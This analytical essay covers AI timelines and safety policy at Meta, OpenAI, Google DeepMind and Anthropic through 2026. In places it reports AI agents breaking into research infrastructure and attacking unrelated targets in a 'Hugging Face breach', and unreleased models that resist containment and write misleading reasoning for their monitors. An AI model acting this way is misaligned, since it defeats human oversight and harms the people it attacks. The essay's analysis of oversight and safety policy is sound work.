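In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, now reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025). The division took in FAIR, but its most ambitious work went to a new group, TBD Lab, whose couple of dozen researchers sat near Zuckerberg's desk. Axios reported in October that Meta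 was cutting about 600 jobs in the division, some of them at FAIR, but none at TBD Lab.

LeCun went to see Zuckerberg in November and said he could develop world models "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta" and share the cost with other companies, as he recalled in WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*. Zuckerberg replied that they could work together. On 19 November, LeCun told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year (Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025).

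His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. The investors, who included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, valued it at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it had about a dozen employees. LeCun became executive chair, and Alexandre LeBrun, who had run the French health company Nabla, became chief executive.

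### The two programmes in late 2026

AMI is trying to build world models, which could be used in robotics and transport. Shortly before he left Meta, LeCun predicted "baby" versions within 12 months and larger ones within a few years. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from his circle in late May 2026 offered theoretical support for JEPA but showed that current world models are still brittle.

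In August the forecasting company FutureSearch was still estimating when AMI would release its first public product or model, and noted that LeCun had indicated it might not do so for about five years. FutureSearch ranked AMI last on every measure among the billion-dollar startups founded by researchers who had left large laboratories. The ranking's author conceded that this might mainly reflect his own belief in LLMs. A company doing long-term research should also score poorly on early products, so the ranking is weak evidence about whether LeCun is right.

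LeCun has not softened his views. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (October 2026), he called Amodei "deluded" and blamed the Hugging Face breach on badly designed sandboxes. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do.

Zuckerberg has become more definite. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the manifesto he wrote in summer 2026, states that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". A year earlier he had called this only a possibility worth betting on. A manifesto is also advertising, so the change in tone may not reflect a change in his private forecast. He told Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, that he was publishing it because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models".

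Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, put more weight on products. He said in July that having a leading model was very important but not enough to win (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*). That position makes sense even if superintelligence is far off.

Neither man's forecast has failed yet. Zuckerberg's two to three years end between July 2027 and July 2028, and most of LeCun's decade remains.

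### How much of the split was about dates

LeCun gave several reasons for leaving Meta, none of them about when advanced AI would arrive. He told WIRED that Meta had to catch up with other companies on LLMs, "which is not my interest" (eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*). He told Heikkilä that staying had become politically difficult and that the people Meta had hired for its superintelligence project were "completely LLM-pilled". He also said that world models had uses that didn't interest Meta, such as jet engines and heavy industry. He was seeking investors for a rival method at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the failings of LLMs.

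LeCun would probably have left Meta even if he and Zuckerberg had agreed about dates. If Zuckerberg had accepted that human-level AI was ten years away but still expected LLMs to achieve it, he would have hired much the same people more slowly, and LeCun would still have called their work a dead end. If Zuckerberg had still expected human-level AI soon but thought world models would achieve it, he would have had strong reason to give LeCun the chips and staff.

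Dates may have mattered more to Zuckerberg's choice. LeCun said that Zuckerberg "really likes" the new architecture and thinks "maybe that's the future", according to Briefly's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun says the Big Tech giant won't*. If so, Zuckerberg had not rejected the method. But a company that acts as if superintelligence could be ready by 2028 has little reason to choose a method that needs several years to scale up. LLMs were much further along, so even someone who thought world models had better long-term prospects could prefer LLMs on a short timeline. Competition was another reason to choose them, because OpenAI and Google were already ahead of Meta with products people used.

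The two men also had different goals. LeCun prefers the term "advanced machine intelligence" to AGI, and his standard includes competence in the physical world. Zuckerberg described to Lessin a personal superintelligence that would help people with their work, relationships and creative projects, often through smart glasses. If by 2028 Meta were selling an assistant that outperformed people at most desk work but couldn't guide a robot around a kitchen, Zuckerberg might say his bet had succeeded, while LeCun could still deny that the assistant had reached human level.

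The reporting line is a plausible but partial explanation. LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", and said Wang learned fast but had no research experience. When Heikkilä suggested that LeCun was now taking orders from younger people, he denied it: "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He may have resented the change more than he admitted, but he had been publicly criticising LLMs for more than a year before Wang arrived.

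The failure of Llama 4 led Zuckerberg to reorganise, which helps explain the timing. LeCun was not responsible for the failure, as he had done almost nothing on Meta's LLMs since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. When Lessin asked whether Meta had felt behind after Llama 4, Zuckerberg said only that the field kept moving faster than the company expected. He told Heath more directly that Meta had not been on the path it needed to be on to be at the frontier, so he had decided to build a new lab.

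The evidence that publication policy drove LeCun out is weaker. Open research was one of his conditions in 2013, and he had insisted that Meta release Llama openly. Fortune reported in July 2025 that Zuckerberg had argued for open models in 2024 but had said that a big enough change in capabilities might make releasing them unsafe. LeCun did not mention publication policy when he gave Heikkilä his reasons for leaving. He says AMI will build open-source technology, but ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article, lists AMI among the secretive companies.

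### Keeping both bets, or letting one go

A company that pursues two methods is protected if one fails. It can move chips and staff to whichever is doing better, and it owns the results of both. Meta could easily have afforded to pursue both. The $1.03 billion that AMI raised is about 7% of what Meta put into Scale AI and less than 0.2% of the $600 billion Meta pledged.

The greater strain was on people and attention. Zuckerberg wanted the smallest group that could hold the whole project in their heads, with more compute per researcher than any other lab. A second programme takes some of that compute and his time. It is also awkward to recruit LLM researchers, reportedly with offers of up to $100 million, while the chief scientist says their field is a dead end. LeCun was sure many people at Meta wished he would stop saying so.

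The less favoured method can also suffer. LeCun complained that Meta's product teams chose what was "safe and proved" over new ideas from research. Backing a second method as a hedge protects a company only if its managers are willing to use the results.

Outside Meta, LeCun can sell to jet engine makers and share his costs with other companies. Meta no longer has to defend its strategy against its own chief scientist. The company keeps the work his team did there, including V-JEPA 2, a video model published in June 2025, although the paper on it is public.

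Meta gave up a claim on LeCun's future work. It did not invest in AMI, though at the March price a 10% stake would have cost about $450 million. LeCun said in March that the two companies were discussing a collaboration, perhaps on assistants for Meta's glasses. If world models succeed, Meta may have to buy them on terms that its competitors can also get. It has also lost its most senior critic of LLMs, who would have been well placed to argue for a change of course if LLM progress stalled.

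## Safety plans with a deadline and safety plans without one

Zuckerberg planned around an early date so that Meta would have enough chips if superintelligence came soon. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about safety research in July 2023, when it formed a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI far more capable than people. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have relied less on deadlines. They tie many of their safeguards to what their models can do.

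### OpenAI's four-year team

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Sutskever and Leike wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive before the end of the decade. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and run it on a very large amount of compute. Their four-year deadline is July 2027.

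OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". After the team broke up, half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated this compute. They said the team got far less, from an ordinary research budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. One of them said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI could have meant equal amounts each year, or very little until the fourth year. If it meant the latter, it had not yet broken its promise when the team ended after ten months, but nobody could then check whether it would have kept it. The promised compute would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total over time, because the 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023 and the company was buying much more.

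The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would have to do with superintelligence. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor but still short of GPT-4's full ability.

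Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. But Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports what Fortune's unnamed sources said. Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

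Neither man publicly blamed a disagreement about when superintelligence would arrive. Leike's complaint was about priorities, and he could have made it even to colleagues who shared his timeline. An expected date can influence how a company divides its chips, since a manager who expects superintelligence in 2045 will see little harm in postponing a safety experiment for a product launch. But no public document shows that OpenAI's leaders reasoned this way.

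### The research intern and the automated researcher

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI expected to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). OpenAI gives March 2028 as the date for the second target. Both targets concern AI's capabilities rather than its safety, but OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will also work on alignment, as Sutskever and Leike had hoped. March 2028 is eight months after their deadline.

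On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agent effort for every working day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

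The other evidence also suggests that the agents are useful assistants that still need supervision. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute.

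OpenAI probably did meet the target, because its definition allows for human direction. However, it set the target, wrote the definition and measured the result itself, and Fortune (2026) described the target as met by the company's "own metrics". The claim is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can forecast its own products a year ahead, which fits Todd's finding about company leaders. It is weak evidence about whether the second target is realistic, because an automated researcher would have to do much of the planning and judging that people still do.

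In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement. The Superalignment team's deadline was then ten months away.

### A promise that depends on a forecast

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a possible trigger.

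This trigger is itself a forecast. An OpenAI director who gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years would see a duty to help, but one who gave it a 40% chance would not. The directors would also have to agree on what counts as AGI and whether the rival was safety-conscious. Anyone who shared Amodei's hunch that a "country of geniuses" would arrive within one to three years, and expected Anthropic to build it first, might have thought the condition was nearly met.

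OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It has wide discretion, because it offered the two-year condition only as an example and would be judging a direct competitor. Its president has also believed since September 2026 that OpenAI has already reached AGI, which would mean that no rival can reach it first.

### Google DeepMind's plan for an unknown date

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind began their safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by saying that they were highly uncertain when powerful AI would arrive but found it plausible by 2030. By powerful AI they meant systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Someone who puts the chance of this by 2030 at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 60% can both accept the word "plausible", so the plan doesn't require them to agree on a median date.

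Shah and colleagues concluded that a developer should be able to put its safety measures in place quickly at any time. They therefore focused on measures that fit the way companies already train and run models. One is to have AI systems point out flaws in another model's answers, so that people can judge work they could not check alone. Another is to monitor a model while it runs and limit what it can access, so that even a model with bad goals would have trouble doing serious damage.

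The plan relies on the assumption that abilities will not jump suddenly as developers add compute and research effort. If that is true, researchers can find problems in weaker models and fix them before they build stronger ones. But the assumption does not limit how fast progress happens in calendar time. Shah and colleagues thought AI might speed up AI research, in which case several years of smooth progress could happen in a few months, and a company would have much less time to respond to each warning.

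This kind of plan is a hedge, and it has a drawback if AGI arrives late. Ideas that need ten years of basic research get less attention than ideas that researchers can add to next year's model. Someone confident that AGI would not arrive before 2050 would probably spend more on the slower ideas.

### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have stated safeguards in place once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and included a promise to delay a model if the safeguards were not ready. People with very different timelines can support the same commitment. An executive who expects the dangerous ability in 2045 may think the promise won't restrict the company for two decades, while one who expects it next year may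 think the promise is urgently needed.

Anthropic adopted commitments of this form in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

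Both companies have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, because such a system could quickly help create other dangerous abilities. The table compares Google DeepMind's third version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. The last row refers to RAND's five-level security scale, on which level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable states.

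| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | A model could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |
| Speeding up progress | AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
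| Security against theft | Roughly RAND level 4, as a recommendation for the whole industry | RAND level 4 for replacing researchers, level 3 for speeding up progress |

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective. Effective compute then grows ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because research also depends on compute.

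The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy made an important part of it less binding. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to follow the recommendations only in some situations where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Google DeepMind also notes that its measures will protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

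Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the rewrite among Anthropic's failings because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic can still pause when its policy does not require it to, as it did in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model. But a colleague who disagrees about the urgency can no longer rely on the policy to force a pause, and the decision returns to the people whose forecasts differ.

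OpenAI has its own threshold policy, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI responded within days by requiring its researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips assigned to certain kinds of training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%.

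The same episode shows a limit on how much such policies can slow progress. Researchers moved much of the freed compute to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the total barely changed.

### Starting before the warning

A company that commits to having a safeguard ready at a threshold still has to decide when to start building it. Ines and Paul, two invented colleagues, work at a company with a test that should give a warning some time before a model becomes dangerous. The safeguard takes 18 months to build, and both are sure it will be ready in time if work starts today. If work starts only when the warning comes, the safeguard will be late if the dangerous ability follows in less than 18 months. Ines puts the chance of that at 50%, and Paul at 10%.

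Starting today costs $5 million more than waiting, because the company spends money sooner and may build something it never needs. Being late would cause $100 million in harm, so waiting causes an average of $50 million in harm by Ines's forecast and $10 million by Paul's. Both figures are higher than $5 million, so both should want to start today. If starting today cost $20 million more instead, Ines should still want to start, but Paul should want to wait.

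| | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the safeguard is late if they wait | 50% | 10% |
| Average harm from waiting | $50 million | $10 million |
| Better choice if starting today costs $5 million | Start | Start |
| Better choice if starting today costs $20 million | Start | Wait |

In general, starting today is better if the chance of being late is higher than the extra cost of starting today divided by the harm of being late. This threshold is 5% in the cheaper case and 20% in the more expensive one. Ines and Paul don't need to resolve their disagreement when both their forecasts put the chance of being late above the threshold, or both put it below.

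When the two forecasts lead to opposite choices, a shorter lead time may help. Suppose the company can spend $4 million today on designs and equipment, so that only six months of work remain after the warning. Ines then puts the chance of being late at 15%, and Paul puts it at 2%. For Ines, the preparation costs $4 million plus $15 million of average harm, or $19 million, slightly less than the $20 million cost of starting in full. For Paul, the total is $6 million, less than the $10 million he expects to lose by waiting. Both should now choose the preparation. Measures that a developer can apply quickly, which Shah and colleagues prefer, have the same advantage.

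Anthropic has also begun some slow work before it has to. Its plans for AI that automates research include ambitious projects to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers, and it had launched these projects by April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Two months earlier, it had judged its newest model still below its threshold for automating even entry-level research.

### Asking the staff

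Anthropic reached that February judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly by surveying its own employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it asked 16 of them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so. The question was partly about timing, because the staff had to guess how much more useful the model would become in three months.

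METR (2026), reviewing the argument in May, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It found that one of the 16 had not answered and that Anthropic had counted this as a no, leaving at most 15 real answers. Even if Anthropic had picked those 15 at random from a much larger staff, it could have missed a substantial minority who disagreed. If 18% of all employees thought the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

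METR also criticised the survey's wording and limited choice of answers. If people can only answer yes or no, an employee who sees a 40% chance and one who sees a 1% chance will probably both say no. A company deciding whether to start an 18-month safeguard should care a great deal about the difference.

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than the ones programmers use now, and people today could make the opposite mistake. An employee might underrate a new model after trying it for a few days without changing how they work.

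METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone. It accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low based on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. It recommended larger surveys, more detailed answers and measures that would give earlier warning. It expected Anthropic to publish a revised report.

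Anthropic also tests how well its models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, gives scores of 54.8%, 50.3% and 62.8% on this test. A score is easier to compare over time than a survey of colleagues, but somebody still has to decide what score would mean that a model can do the job.

### Arguments about dates in another form

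Critics of thresholds can object that colleagues who disagree about dates will disagree about tests and safety margins instead. Suppose Ines and Paul's company considers a model dangerous if it scores 80 on a test, and the company's best model scores 44. Ines expects scores to rise by two points a month and Paul expects one. To leave 18 months for the safeguard, Ines would set the warning at 44 and start work today. Paul would set it at 62, which he expects a model to reach in 18 months. They would disagree about the warning score because they expect progress at different speeds.

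Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", with an alert level meant to show when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests. To set that level, the company must estimate how much models will improve between rounds. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company admitted that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence, and that in one area it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

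Anthropic's current threshold for faster progress is met if the company observes that progress has doubled or expects that it will. Either way, staff must estimate how fast AI would have improved without automation, then decide how much of the difference came from AI rather than from extra chips and employees. Someone who already expects AI to accelerate its own development may interpret the same data differently from someone who doesn't.

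METR's reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, give real examples of such judgements. In that report Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misaligned models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

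In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

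If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, it may stop being low when they can, so the date matters again. Two people who accept the October review in full could still disagree about whether Anthropic has six months or ten years to improve its safeguards.

METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So a company and an outside reviewer can share extensive private data and agree about the danger without agreeing on whether the models have crossed a threshold.

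Readers outside Anthropic have little chance of settling the question. In a second study published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it.

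Anthropic accepts part of the objection. In February it wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. In its current policy it adds that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and has arranged for outsiders to review its own argument.

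A defender of thresholds could add that a dispute about last month's test results is easier to resolve than one about a forecast for 2035. METR could examine a particular model and find a miscounted answer, but no reviewer can check a long-range forecast that way. This advantage is smaller for safeguards that take years to put in place, because the company has to start before the decisive results exist.

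Sometimes a company can also act as though a model had crossed the threshold without deciding whether it has. If a model could automate entry-level research, Anthropic's earlier policy required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report in February, although it had judged that model to be below the threshold. A report takes fairly few resources, so an employee who thought the threshold was years away had little reason to object.

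## Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026: whether to slow down

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly asked for slower progress in AI, including at their own companies. Many of the best-known people on both sides of the argument that followed thought very capable AI was close, so the argument was seldom about when it would arrive.

### A week in September

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. In it he recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". According to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he now believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.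 According to Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki said OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself if it had to. But he thought it could not solve the problem alone, so he wanted international coordination to enforce safety standards.

OpenAI had already slowed down briefly that summer. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had broken into its research infrastructure, according to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for about two weeks. This later stage of training rewards a model for outputs that score well.

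On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", and accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

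Four days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said slowing down had been one of the main topics at OpenAI for weeks.

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). His second was his alarm at the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states.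 Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

He had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could make good use of the time, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

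### Similar dates, different decisions

Coxon, who resigned, and Amodei, who stayed, expected trouble at about the same time. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay, & Asimov's Three Laws*). Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That means between March and September 2027, slightly before Coxon's date. They described different events and neither gave a full range of probabilities, but nothing in their statements suggests that Coxon left because he expected powerful AI sooner.

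They disagreed about whether a careful company makes the race safer by taking part in it. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, illustrated Anthropic's position with rough numbers in a reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In the example, Anthropic's leaders think there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would therefore lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. If a common slowdown would raise the chance above 80%, the leaders should ask for one but refuse to stop alone, which is what Amodei did.

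Someone who thought Anthropic was no more careful than its competitors would give the same percentage in both cases and see no safety benefit in staying. Coxon's remark that neither company was behaving responsibly suggests he may hold this view, though he gave no figures. The example also leaves out the fact, which Amodei acknowledges, that a leading company that pushes ahead makes the whole field move faster. By staying in the race, Anthropic may therefore lower both percentages.

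### The companies and officials who objected

The agreement of 12 September did not cover the whole industry or settle the details. *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026) draws on a Financial Times report from the following week about how the companies had divided. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing common safety standards and independent testing of advanced models. One idea was an industry-funded supervisory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Musk said "Dario is right" about the pace, but was wary of a body through which the largest laboratories could write the rules.

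Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Zuckerberg argued that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to build safe AI. He accepted independent testing but not a common pace or rules. Huang was wary of slowing all development by the same amount. Both had business reasons for their views. Nvidia sells more chips when companies build more AI, and Meta feared that rules written in advance would favour large competitors that keep their models closed.

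Both men opposed the slowdown, though neither thought advanced AI was far away. Zuckerberg had written that summer that people would be able to use superintelligence within a few years. In the week of Astra's release, according to Curi and colleagues, Huang had spoken openly of the arrival of AGI. They appear to disagree with Amodei about how dangerous the technology is and who can be trusted to restrain it, although their commercial interests make it hard to tell how much of this they sincerely believe.

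The American government objected because of China. "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause," the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September. He thought that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Amodei opposes a complete stop partly because he, too, wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead, and that some agreement with China is worth attempting.

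Other critics distrusted the people proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom. But Karpf objected to letting Amodei set the pace of AI development while his company, Anthropic, was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, warned that large AI companies could use safety as a pretext for rules that suited them.

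Spending on lobbying gives such critics some support. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million lobbying the federal government, about double its spending a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about triple its spending a year earlier. The Financial Times concluded that both companies wanted to prevent excessive regulation as well as to influence the rules. However, a company that sincerely wanted strict rules would also have to lobby for them, so the totals alone are weak evidence of motive.

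*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed profit among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to hold very large initial public offerings. OpenAI then said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

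### Doubts about the strongest models

By late November some employees were arguing about models that already existed. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The models were hard to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

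Some employees thought researchers could fix the problems. Others wanted to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies, and a third group wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models well feared that their leaders would put profit first.

This news report is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but weak evidence of how many people held each view. Its two dozen sources are a small and probably unrepresentative part of two large companies, and people who are worried have more reason to call a journalist. The report also includes no forecasts that would show whether the sources disagreed about when advanced AI will arrive. They disagreed about whether anyone could make the existing models safe, and knowing when the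 next ones would arrive would not settle that.

Anthropic objected to the idea of keeping models in-house. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training. The Hugging Face breach supports this, because the models that caused it had not been released. Keeping a model in-house protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but it doesn't stop the model from escaping during testing or prevent the company's own researchers from using it to build a stronger one.

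### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Six days after that report, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

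Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so that safeguards can keep up with development. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) treats this pause as the main news. The filters are meant to stop customers from using a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whereas the training delay addresses the worry that a poorly aligned model could cause harm by itself.

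The third measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The wait is meant to leave time between generations of AI, because people may have only a few days to examine a new model if it immediately starts helping to build its successor. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait than the one Anthropic is testing, initially of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

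A company can announce a delay it would have needed anyway. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training in any case. Outsiders can't check this, because they haven't seen the original schedule. Evaluators working inside Anthropic might be able to, and Amodei says some have started.

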